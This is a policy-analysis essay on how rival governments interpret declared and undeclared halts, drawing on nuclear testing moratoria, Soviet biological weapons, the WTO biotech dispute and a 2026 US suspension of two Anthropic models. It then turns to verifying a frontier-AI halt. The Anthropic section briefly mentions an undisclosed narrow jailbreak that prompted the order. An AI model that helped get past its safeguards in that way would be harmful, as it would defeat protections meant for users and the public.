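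The Reagan administration was unmoved and accused Gorbachev of trying to "confuse the domestic debate about the need for American nuclear testing". The debate went partly his way when the House of Representatives tried to cut off funds for tests above one kiloton, but the House could not bind the president by itself. Gorbachev had gained little from his restraint and was under pressure from his military, so he resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of the year.

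Better evidence of a halt did not persuade the American government, which wanted to keep testing, to stop. Race models predict this response from a rival in a prisoner's dilemma. But the government did not speed up its testing to exploit the halt either, and it conducted fewer tests in 1986 than in 1984.

### A halt by act of Congress

The American halt of 1992 is the nearest precedent for legislation that stops frontier AI. Gorbachev had begun another moratorium on October 5, 1991, and France announced its first on April 8, 1992. Three weeks later the United States tested again. Senator Mark Hatfield was already drafting a moratorium, and UNIDIR credits the French announcement with helping him recruit 53 co-sponsors. American legislators could cite the foreign halts because those governments had declared them openly.

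Three versions of the American nuclear test ban treated testing by rivals differently. As a senator explained in the Congressional Record, the House wanted a one-year ban that would end if the former Soviet Union tested. The text that Hatfield introduced on August 3 prohibited underground tests after September 30, 1996, with no such exception. The final law, section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992), added that the prohibition would lift if "a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". UNIDIR attributes the addition to lobbying by President George H. W. Bush's administration.

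Bush opposed a halt to testing. In its *Statement of Administration Policy*, the White House had argued that the House's moratorium would delay safety improvements to American weapons. But Hatfield had put his amendment into a large spending bill, and the president could not veto the amendment alone. With an election a month away and money in the bill for Texas and other important states, Bush signed it on October 2 and called the test limits "highly objectionable". A foreign government watching would have learned that Congress wanted a halt the president opposed.

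| Period | What the law allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | No American tests | The United States, Russia, France and Britain tested nothing |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | Up to 15 tests, if Congress did not object | The United States tested nothing; China tested seven times and France six |
| From October 1996 | No underground tests, unless a foreign state tested first | India's tests of May 1998 lifted the prohibition, but the United States still didn't test |

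The rules for the middle period resembled an affirmative safety requirement, except that the president had to satisfy them. Before any test, the president had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could reject it by resolution. Each report could cover at most five tests. Most tests had to involve warheads with modern safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident, and the president had to include a plan for installing those features in the arsenal. The president could still lawfully resume testing, but UNIDIR points out that this requirement made it much less attractive, because it committed the government to paying for the upgrades.

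These rules probably helped the halt survive its first deadline. Few people had expected it to last beyond nine months. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, recalled in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that President Clinton at one point nearly asked for nine tests, three of them for Britain. UNIDIR describes a divided cabinet. The secretaries of defence and state argued that Congress had made a deal to allow 15 tests. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, asked for time to hear from the weapons laboratories, then concluded that the arsenal's safety and reliability didn't require more tests.

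On July 3, 1993, Clinton extended the halt until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests". He said American tests would ensure that other countries resumed testing too. The White House's *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993) called this a "no first test" policy and listed reciprocal restraint by other nuclear powers among the grounds for extending the halt again. If another state tested, Clinton would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them. This condition was separate from the foreign-test clause in the statute, which applied only to tests after September 1996.

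### China's test of October 1993

American officials soon learned that China was preparing a test for early October. In the Department of Energy's declassified *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (September 17, 1993), O'Leary told Clinton that threatening to resume testing was unlikely to change China's plans. She wrote that the United States would need six to nine months to prepare a test, and that if it went ahead, Russia, France and Britain would probably follow. She recommended that Clinton defend the moratorium in public, contact the Chinese leadership himself, and privately ask the leaders of those three countries to do the same.

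More than 20 governments asked China not to test, but it went ahead on October 5. VERTIC, a small British research group, used commercial satellite images and seismic data to publish details within hours, according to UNIDIR. China first suggested that the event was an earthquake, then admitted the test the next day.

Clinton carried out the milder half of his threat by ordering the Department of Energy to prepare for tests in 1994. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993) made the final decision depend on four considerations, including the safety value of more tests and progress towards a treaty. Analysts saw the order as a diplomatic jab and a cautious way to keep the option open, according to an Associated Press report in The Roanoke Times, *China Conducts Nuclear Test* (1993). The South China Morning Post reported that 24 senators from both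 parties had urged Clinton not to resume testing. Britain called his order "very reasonable", and Russia expressed "deep regret" about China's test, according to The Independent.

The United States never held the tests it had prepared for. In March 1994 Clinton extended the moratorium through September 1995 (Christian Science Monitor, *US Stands Committed To Nuclear Test Ban*). He later promised to continue the moratorium until a test ban treaty came into force (Christian Science Monitor, *Why Clinton Softens Stance On Nuclear Testing Ban*). When China tested again in August 1995, the White House expressed deep regret and again asked it to stop, but did not mention American tests (*Press Secretary Statement on China Nuclear Test*, 1995).

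China tested nuclear weapons more often during the American halt, but the approach of a test ban treaty explains the increase at least as well as the halt does. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that China had conducted 38 tests in about three decades, compared with more than 900 by the United States and more than 700 by the Soviet Union. China's rate rose from roughly 1.3 tests a year over those decades to about 2.3 a year between July 1993 and July 1996, when it tested seven times. It had decided in the late 1980s that its warheads needed modernising, and from 1993 it could see that a treaty ending all testing was coming.

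Announcing a halt in advance can encourage a rush before it starts. If two governments agreed to stop frontier training in eighteen months, each would have a reason to start its largest runs early. An immediate halt would avoid that, but a rival that was behind would have less reason to agree to it.

### From the statute to a treaty

The law required the president to plan for a multilateral test ban by September 30, 1996. Ledogar took this as an instruction to finish a treaty by then, because Congress would not let the United States test after that date unless another country did. On July 20, 1993, American diplomats submitted Clinton's announcement to the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for arms control talks (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 93/07/20 from the representative of the United States of America*, 1993). Three weeks later, the conference agreed on a mandate to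 negotiate the ban.

UNIDIR considers the Russian, French and American nuclear-testing moratoria a crucial, "arguably a causal", factor in bringing governments to negotiate. It also suggests that Boris Yeltsin and President Mitterrand might not have meant to stop for long, but that the American law made it harder for them to resume once the United States had stopped testing and committed itself to a treaty. A leaked memo from February 1992 showed Yeltsin willing to resume Russian tests, and Mitterrand may have expected other powers to carry on testing, which would have given France an excuse to restart. France did resume testing in September 1995, under a new president, but stopped for good after six tests.

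Other factors besides the moratoria favored a test ban. The Cold War had ended, and in 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it, so countries without nuclear weapons could demand a test ban in return. UNIDIR's history also gives campaigners a leading part, though it may understate how far the nuclear powers were acting on their own calculations. Still, the halt shifted the pressure to other states. Ledogar recalled that once the United States had stopped testing, the pressure fell on France and China.

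Although the halts were public, the governments disagreed about what counted as a test. Ledogar describes private talks among the five nuclear powers in which the United States wanted to allow explosions equivalent to four or five pounds of TNT, Russia wanted ten tons and France at one point suggested 200 tons. Russia and China objected that only the Americans could learn much from very small explosions. On August 11, 1995, Clinton backed a ban on even these. Opponents at home thought he had gone much too far, and the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* called it "unilateral nuclear disarmament". Negotiators on AI would face a similar argument over fine-tuning and small experiments, and each side would try to exempt the work it did best.

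In 1996 some senators tried to loosen the American deadline for ending nuclear tests. The administration warned in a letter printed in the Congressional Record that their amendment risked "delaying or derailing" the negotiations, and the Senate did not change the law. That summer China announced that it would hold one more test and then join the moratorium in September, as The Independent reported. It held its last test on July 29, and the test ban treaty opened for signature on September 24.

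The treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* still contains the foreign-test clause, but India's tests in 1998 released the United States from the prohibition, so American restraint since then has been voluntary. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* reported that this restraint continued, and that the State Department doubted whether Russia and China had avoided very small explosions. Two months later President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries.

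### The Soviet response to the end of American biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years and closed or converted its production facilities. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. At about the same time, it began a large secret expansion of its own programme, including a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

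This is the most worrying precedent for a declared halt, but its lesson depends on whether Soviet leaders believed the Americans had really stopped. If they did, they expanded to take advantage of the halt. If they thought the Americans were continuing in secret, the announcement had not convinced them, and they expanded out of fear.

The available testimony mostly points to disbelief. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its biological weapons programme. American intelligence may have encouraged this disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, argued in 2000 that a double agent had passed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing, perhaps to make the Soviets waste money. However, Alibek joined the Soviet programme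 only in 1975, after the leadership had decided to expand it. Officials who broke a treaty also had an obvious reason to say they thought others were breaking it.

Soviet leaders also had a motive that didn't depend on American weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), say that a large part was played by scientists such as Yuri Ovchinnikov, who warned the leadership that the country was falling behind in genetics. Military funding was a way to catch up. The programme might have grown whatever Nixon had said, and his announcement could have changed little except how secret it was.

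Nixon's halt was public, but outsiders could check only part of it. Visitors who saw an empty factory could not rule out that the work was continuing in another laboratory. Biological weapons research needs little space and looks much like medical research. In these respects, it resembles AI research more than a nuclear explosion does.

### Quick agreement in 1991 and partial agreement in 2022

On September 27, 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, take tactical weapons off its ships, and stand its bombers down from alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for it to agree. Gorbachev responded eight days later with a speech announcing comparable cuts and the testing moratorium that France and the United States later joined. The two leaders' pledges became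 known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

The United States and the Soviet Union had no signed agreement, and neither could inspect the other's withdrawals. But a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had left both governments worried about losing control of warheads scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union. Gorbachev had good reason to withdraw them whatever Bush did, and the American announcement let him do it without seeming to surrender. Later, when the shared fear had faded, American officials complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

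The anti-satellite pledge of April 2022 was far easier to check because radar operators in many countries would notice a violation. The United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests five months after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The Americans gave up little by making the pledge because they had already shown in 2008 that they could hit a satellite.

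More than thirty countries made the same pledge, and 155 voted for a UN resolution supporting it that December. Russia and China voted against. They preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space, and objected that the American proposal didn't cover other kinds of anti-satellite weapon. They may also have wanted to keep the option of attacking satellites, since the United States relies heavily on them. Neither is publicly known to have conducted such a test in the three years after the pledge, so their refusal to join isn't evidence that they exploited it. Most of the countries that did join had never planned a test, so a long list of signatories can be weak evidence of how the main rivals will respond.

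### Osgood's strategy of small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a general method for this problem, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state begins with a small concession it can safely make alone. It announces the step in advance, explains that the aim is to lower tension, and invites the rival to respond in whatever way it chooses. It then carries out the step on schedule without waiting for an answer, in a form the rival can check. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes a larger step. If the rival exploits the concession, the state resists that particular move and tries again later. No step may weaken the state's ability to retaliate against an attack.

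Osgood's method requires a state to announce each step, so an undeclared halt cannot follow it. Declaring a complete halt to frontier AI also fits the method badly, because Osgood wanted early steps to be small so that a state could learn about its rival before risking much. A government following him might announce a sixty-day stop on training runs above some size, publish evidence that it had kept to it, and lengthen the stop if the rival did something similar.

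The usual example of a declared halt that led to agreement with a rival is from 1963. UNIDIR recounts that President Kennedy cancelled three nuclear tests that spring. In a speech on June 10, he praised the Soviet people's achievements and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. The Soviet press published the speech, and Moscow agreed to talks. Eight weeks after the speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only months before, and both had just completed large test series. Kennedy's steps probably helped two leaders who already wanted an agreement to reach one quickly.

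Gorbachev also followed much of Osgood's advice with his 1985 testing halt. He announced it, invited a response, extended it without getting one and let foreigners check it. Washington kept testing. Osgood's defenders could point out that he didn't ask for an identical response, and that in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with intrusive inspections. The seismic experiment may have made those inspections easier to imagine. But the treaty covered a different weapon and came ten months after the halt ended, so counting it as a success for Osgood's approach would make the approach hard to disprove.

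The American nuclear test moratorium of the 1990s resembled Osgood's method more closely than its drafters may have intended. It began as a nine-month halt, and Clinton extended it in stages while other countries held back from testing and negotiations advanced. Osgood's method depends on a leader's patience, but the statute usefully departed from it by making a return to testing slow even for an impatient president.

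### What best explains the outcomes

| Halt | Declared by | Conditional? | Could rivals check it? | What the main rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Soviet, American and British leaders | Yes | Yes, except small underground tests | Matched it until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | US president | Yes | Yes | Matched it by treaty within eight weeks |
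| Biological weapons, 1969 | US president | No | Only in part | The Soviet Union signed a treaty, then broke it in secret |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Soviet leader | Extensions depended on the Americans | Yes, increasingly | The United States kept testing, but no faster |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | US president | Mostly no | Barely | Matched it in eight days |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | US Congress | Yes | Yes, except very small tests | Russia kept its halt; China joined after seven more tests |
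| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | US vice president | No | Yes | Russia and China refused to join |

Every halt in the table was public, so openness can't explain why some rivals matched them and others didn't. At most, the cases show that a public halt doesn't reliably provoke a race. The Soviet biological programme is the only clear case of a rival expanding after a halt, and the announcement may not have caused that expansion. China's faster testing is a less clear case.

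Verification seems to matter more for keeping states to an agreement than for persuading them to join one. The United States could verify Gorbachev's moratorium but ignored it, while Gorbachev matched Bush's withdrawals within days even though he could barely verify them. Verification may still limit the harm when a halt fails, because it makes activity harder to hide. China could not hide its nuclear tests and was criticized for them, whereas the Soviet Union secretly built a biological weapons industry while party to a treaty banning such weapons.

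The rival's own interest best fits how each rival responded. In 1991 Moscow wanted its warheads back, and in 1963 both sides wanted to step away from a crisis. China was far behind in tests and stopped when it had finished its series. The Reagan administration wanted new weapons. However, anyone can find an interest to fit an outcome after the event. The explanation is most convincing for China, because the gap in test numbers was public before October 1993, and O'Leary predicted then that American threats would not change China's plans.

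Pressure from other states can also change a rival's interests, and an open halt helps them apply it. France and China faced demands to stop from dozens of governments that could point to the American halt. Such pressure would be harder to organise if the state that had halted denied it.

Governments did not always resume testing when the conditions they had set for a halt were broken. Soviet tests in November 1958, China's test in 1993 and India's tests in 1998 each gave the United States a reason or a legal right to resume, but it held back each time. Gorbachev did resume after an American test in 1987. A rival therefore can't tell from a condition's wording whether a government will act on it. It may also matter which countries the condition covers. If a law ended an AI halt when any foreign state crossed a compute threshold, a third country could release the United States from its promise,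 as India did, even while China was keeping its own.

Seven cases are too few to estimate precisely how often rivals exploit a declared halt. If the Soviet biological programme is the only case of exploitation, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from below 1% to about 58%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent, and some are linked. Gorbachev's speech of October 5, 1991, responded to one halt in the table and helped to bring about another.

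Governments also tend to declare halts that require them to give up little. The United States stopped nuclear testing after more than a thousand explosions, and gave up biological weapons when it had nuclear ones to deter an attack. A country that stopped frontier AI while its companies were still improving their models quickly would be giving up much more, and its rival would have more to gain by continuing. Successful cheating may also be missing from the record. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme largely because two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992, about two decades after Nixon announced the American halt.

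## How foreign governments read halts that nobody declared

Every halt in the arms control cases was public, so rivals at least knew what the halting state claimed to have stopped. Foreign governments had less information from 1998 to 2004, when Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops but denied it. Three countries that export such crops, the United States, Canada and Argentina, brought a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against the European Communities, the name under which the European Union then acted in trade law. A panel of three experts heard the case, which shows in unusual detail how outsiders try to prove that an undeclared halt exists.

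### How approvals stopped without a ban

European law allowed genetically modified crops, but a 1990 directive required a company to get approval for each one before growing or selling it. The authorities gave approval only if they found no risk to health or the environment. This affirmative safety requirement involved many officials.

Wüger's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (2006) describes the procedure. A company applied to one member country, which assessed the risks. If other countries objected and nobody could settle the disagreement, the European Commission, the Communities' executive, drafted a decision for a committee of national representatives. Approval needed a qualified majority, with larger countries casting more votes. If the committee did not reach one, national ministers in the Council had three months to decide. If they also failed to decide, the Commission could itself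 approve the crop. The company still needed written consent from the country where it had applied. The procedure as a whole had no time limit.

The last approval came in October 1998. At a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to suspend new authorisations until the Communities had full rules on labelling and tracing these products. The five held 30 of the 87 votes at the time, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority.

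They could therefore block a crop in the committee and the Council, but could not stop the Commission from approving it afterwards. The halt also depended on the Commission holding back. After approvals resumed, the Council still regularly failed to reach a majority, and the Commission approved the crops alone. It could probably have ended the halt years earlier this way.

Many applications never got that far. Wüger reports that in most cases several countries repeatedly asked the applicants for more information. When a revised directive replaced the old one in October 2002, applicants had to update their files and the authorities had to assess them again. A few crops passed every stage, but the national authority then withheld its consent. Officials could defend each delay as careful regulation without rejecting anything, which left waiting companies with no refusal to show to a court, a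 journalist or a foreign government.

### How the panel inferred a moratorium

The panel found that the Communities had applied a "general de facto moratorium" from June 1999 to August 2003. According to *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), a summary in InforMEA's environmental law database, the moratorium was general because it applied to every pending application and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel attributed it to actions and omissions by the five countries, the Commission, or both.

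The complainants' best evidence was the record of approvals. *Summary of the WTO Interim Report in EC-Biotech* (Peck, 2006) notes that nobody disputed the absence of approvals between October 1998 and August 2003. The European Communities said that approvals had only slowed down, for legitimate reasons such as missing data and new legislation.

Suppose an AI regulator normally approves one frontier model every three months on average, at irregular intervals. The chance of seeing no approvals for t months is then e^(−t/3), which falls to about 5% after nine months. If it normally approves one every six months, outsiders have to wait eighteen months for equally strong evidence. They also need to know the normal rate. European authorities had approved crops before October 1998, but a new AI licensing agency would have no earlier record, so analysts would have to guess the rate from how often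 companies released models before the rule. A long gap makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish a deliberate halt, because a backlog could produce the same gap.

Outsiders therefore needed evidence of intent, and several European governments had supplied it. The five countries had put their plan on record at a ministerial meeting, and Peck reports that the complainants also cited statements in which European officials called the situation a moratorium. The complainants dated the halt from October 1998, after the last approval, but the panel dated it from June 1999, the month of the five-country declaration, which suggests that the panel gave the declaration considerable weight. A government that imposed an undeclared halt on AI might be more careful about what its officials said in public, and it would not usually have five partners announcing their part in it.

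The individual files provided more evidence. The panel found undue delay in the approval procedures for 24 of the 27 products the complainants listed, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative. Examining 27 files is slow, but it can show whether each excuse holds up. The panel could also ask the Communities to explain each one, which a foreign intelligence analyst could not.

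The Communities categorically denied before the panel that a moratorium existed. The panel report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), records their further objection that the complaints failed to identify the "specific measure at issue". If the moratorium had been a statute, the complainants could have cited a section number. Canada used the lack of a text against the Communities, arguing that they had breached a duty to publish the moratorium promptly. That claim failed because the panel found the moratorium unlawful only for the delays it had caused.

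| Date | Event | Time since the last approval |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | Last approval | None |
| June 1999 | Five countries declare that they will block new approvals | 8 months |
| May 2003 | The United States, Canada and Argentina begin the dispute | 4 years 7 months |
| August 2003 | WTO members establish the panel | 4 years 10 months |
| February 2006 | The parties receive the interim report | 7 years 4 months |
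| September 2006 | The WTO publishes the final report | 7 years 11 months |

Even counting from June 1999, the first complaint took almost four years and the panel's published finding took more than seven. These figures overstate how long outsiders took to notice, because anyone who read the minutes of the June 1999 meeting had good reason to expect a halt. The complainants chose when to sue, the parties then asked for extra time, and the panel spent months selecting and consulting scientific experts. Other governments could suspect a halt within a year, but they needed much longer to get a finding that the Communities had to accept.

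### Why the panel did not say whether the halt had ended

The European Communities approved two biotech products in 2004, while the case was still going on. They argued that even if there had been a moratorium, it had ended, so the panel had nothing left to decide. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, explains that the panel rejected this argument and held that it could rule on a measure within its terms of reference even if the measure no longer existed.

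WTO panels normally make no recommendation about a measure that is no longer in force, and the interim report made none about the moratorium. The complainants asked for one. In the final report, the panel recommended that the Communities bring the moratorium into line with their obligations "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. According to a report reposted by Our World Is Not For Sale, a network critical of the WTO, the panel did not rule on whether the moratorium was still in place.

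The panel reasoned that such a murky and complex measure might return, so a conditional recommendation would help settle the dispute. ASIL objects that a panel could say the same of any expired measure, since a government can always reintroduce one. But repealing an ordinary ban leaves a record, and the Communities had never adopted an act that they could repeal. Two approvals showed that the halt was no longer total, but not that officials would now decide the other applications on their merits. A foreign government would face the same problem after an AI regulator's first approval, which could mean a halt was over or one company had obtained an exception.

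The ruling did not end the dispute either. The United States asked in January 2008 for permission to retaliate with trade measures, and a month later agreed with the Communities to suspend the arbitration. USTR still lists the case as pending.

### What the halt gained and cost Europe

The complainants said the halt was more about business protectionism than health or the environment, according to Our World Is Not For Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*, a reposted news story. The Communities said they were defending a legitimate right to assess risks before allowing products onto the market. The timing fits what the five countries said in 1999 fairly well. They had asked for rules on labelling and tracing, those rules were in place by late 2003, and approvals resumed the next year. But a halt meant to keep out American maize could have lasted just as long, and exporters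 who were losing sales had little reason to accept the five countries' explanation.

None of the three complainants stopped approving such crops in response to the halt, but it may have influenced other countries. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, reports that the United States blamed the European halt for contributing to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in biotech products and impede research. This was one side's claim in a lawsuit. If it was right, those countries may have been protecting their own sales to Europe, in which case a state with no such sales would have had no reason to follow them.

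Leaving the halt undeclared did help the Communities in one respect. The panel treated it as a procedural decision to delay approvals, so the Communities didn't have to justify it with a scientific risk assessment. Their only loss over the halt was on undue delay. The same panel found nine bans on particular crops, which Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had openly adopted, unlawful because they did not rest on adequate risk assessments. By the time of the ruling, the Communities could also say that approvals had resumed and that the panel's recommendation would have no practical effect.

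Because the Communities denied that the halt existed, they could hardly defend it. The five countries' argument that approvals should wait for better rules might have persuaded some foreign governments that the halt was precautionary and temporary. The Communities instead had to explain the delays product by product, which made them look evasive when the panel found a general pattern.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

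An American order in June 2026 also imposed a halt without a public law or an announced policy. It restricted access to one company's finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. It is therefore a poor guide to how a rival would read an industry-wide halt, but it does show how much outsiders can learn about an order the government sends privately.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order required it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

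The legal basis was export control, which normally governs sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. American rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in California, which is probably why the order covered employees. Anthropic says only that the government cited "national security authorities". A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe it as a private letter requiring Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access, and add that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models.

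The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one. CNN learned that the government's source was Amazon (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, 2026). Anthropic argued that every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the government had found a requirement that no developer could meet. The government could then have caused an undeclared halt to new releases by sending the same letter to a few more companies.

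On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to organisations that the government had approved. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners approved by the administration, because the government had asked it to. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably have wondered whether Washington was now controlling every frontier release. Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models.

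The order had lasted eighteen days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In a letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg saw, he said the company had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Outsiders got an official account of how the suspension ended, but no description of the test that Anthropic had failed and then passed.

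The public learned of this order within hours, whereas outsiders took years to establish that the European halt had happened. This was partly because Anthropic published a statement, but its customers would have noticed anyway when they lost models they were already using. Customers would be less likely to notice a halt to training, because they would keep their current models and nobody had promised them a new one by a particular date.

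The motive was much less clear than the fact of the suspension. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports the suspension alongside an existing dispute, in which the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said such decisions needed protection from "impulse and political favoritism". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. If informed Americans could not agree whether this was safety policy, a political dispute or trade control, foreign officials would have struggled to tell too.

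Published reactions to the order came mainly from American companies, lawyers and advocacy groups, so it is hard to establish how foreign governments read it. The order's wording gave those governments little reason to see it as restraint, because the people it barred from the models were foreigners, including allies. Lutnick also wrote in his closing post that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A rival would more naturally conclude from this that it needed its own models than that the United States was slowing down.

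### Salmon and the Nobel Peace Prize

Some governments leave a restriction undeclared so that they can punish another state and deny it. In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave its peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. China never announced a sanction, but its authorities soon began inspecting Norwegian salmon for longer and restricting import licences, citing food safety. Norway's share of the Chinese salmon market fell from about 90% in 2010 to about 30% in 2013.

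Because China could deny that the inspections were retaliation for the prize, Norway had little to challenge. Norway raised the issue at a WTO committee but never began a formal dispute. China could also relax the inspections whenever it liked without admitting a change of policy. Yet Norwegians had little doubt about the reason for the inspections, because they had followed so soon after the prize.

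They were less sure what would end the restrictions, since the Norwegian government doesn't control the Nobel Committee and couldn't take back the prize. The two governments restored normal relations only in December 2016, after Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. Without a formal ban to enforce, China also had more trouble keeping Norwegian salmon out. Xianwen Chen and Roberto Garcia, who studied the salmon trade, found that some Norwegian fish still reached Chinese buyers through other countries.

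An unannounced measure can evidently convey displeasure if its timing is striking enough. But a government that wants a reciprocal pause has to convey more, including what it has stopped, for how long, and what it wants in return. Norway took six years to settle terms with a government that was obviously angry.

### What changes when the other side is a military rival

In the crop dispute, the outsiders tried to prove that a halt existed and the European Communities denied it. In a reciprocal pause, the halting state would want its rival to believe in the halt, and could volunteer the kind of files that the panel had to examine one by one. That should make an undeclared halt much easier to establish than the European one, although the rival would worry that the state had chosen which files to show.

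A rival in AI also has less reason than a trading partner to make its suspicions public. Trade disputes leave a public record partly because the halt harms the people who detect it. American farmers lost sales because of the European halt, so their government had a reason to complain. A state that discovered a halt by the leader in AI might say nothing and use the time to catch up, and the leader would not learn that its halt had been noticed.

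Intelligence services could work faster than the panel did, especially with an informant in the licensing agency, and their governments can act without meeting a tribunal's standard of proof. But their evidence is hard to share, because publishing it could expose the informant. Rivals can also plant false reports, as the United States may have done about its biological weapons programme. Each government might become confident in a mistaken conclusion about the other's halt, with no neutral body to correct it.

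Without a tribunal, nobody could make the halting state answer questions. The Communities denied the moratorium throughout, yet they still had to respond to the complainants' evidence and explain their delays. Other governments could then cite the panel's findings. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether American laboratories had stopped, third countries would have little evidence beyond the two governments' statements.

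Mistakes would also be more serious. If the United States had been wrong about European crop approvals, it would have lost a lawsuit. A state that stopped its own AI development because it wrongly believed a rival had halted could lose the race, so it would need to be more certain than a government bringing a trade complaint. It would also have to decide much sooner than the panel, which published its finding more than three years after the first complaint, when the Communities had already resumed approvals.

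## What would have to be verified under each kind of halt

A rival deciding whether to match a halt would want to check it within weeks or months, whereas the WTO panel on European crop approvals took years. What the rival must check depends on the rule behind the halt. If the rule caps training compute, the rival must establish that nobody in the country ran training above the cap. If the rule is an affirmative safety requirement, the rival must establish that the regulator approved no developer and that no developer went ahead without approval.

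Ruling out unapproved training is the hard part, and it is almost the same task as checking a cap. A Chinese analyst with copies of every American refusal letter still wouldn't know whether a company had trained a large model without applying. The analyst would have to look for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar result for an agreement under which every developer must follow an approved safety case, a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Inspectors could check that the training, tests and safeguards matched the safety case. But they would also have to make sure that nobody was developing frontier AI without one, and for that they would rely on methods for detecting large training runs.

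*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the verification of any rule on large-scale AI into four tasks. This section applies them to the two kinds of rule.

| Task | Under a compute cap | Under an affirmative safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out hidden data centres | None that could exceed the cap | None that could do work needing approval |
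| Rule out hidden work in known data centres | No unreported run above the cap | No unreported run that needed approval |
| Confirm that reported work is what the owner says it is | Mainly the number of operations | Also the training data, code, safeguards and test results |
| Decide whether the reported work was allowed | Compare two numbers | Check for an approval, and judge whether the evidence justified it |

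Verifying the safety requirement would take the same search for hidden computing as verifying the cap. It would also mean checking files that companies and regulators would want to keep secret. Once the regulator approves anyone, verification would also depend on a judgement that two governments could dispute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The treaty uses numerical caps, partly to prevent disputes over how to read vaguer wording. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The caps therefore apply to something inspectors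 can count, but which is only loosely related to the danger. A state could stay under a cap and still build a system that alarmed its rival, without breaching the treaty.

### How big a prohibited run would be

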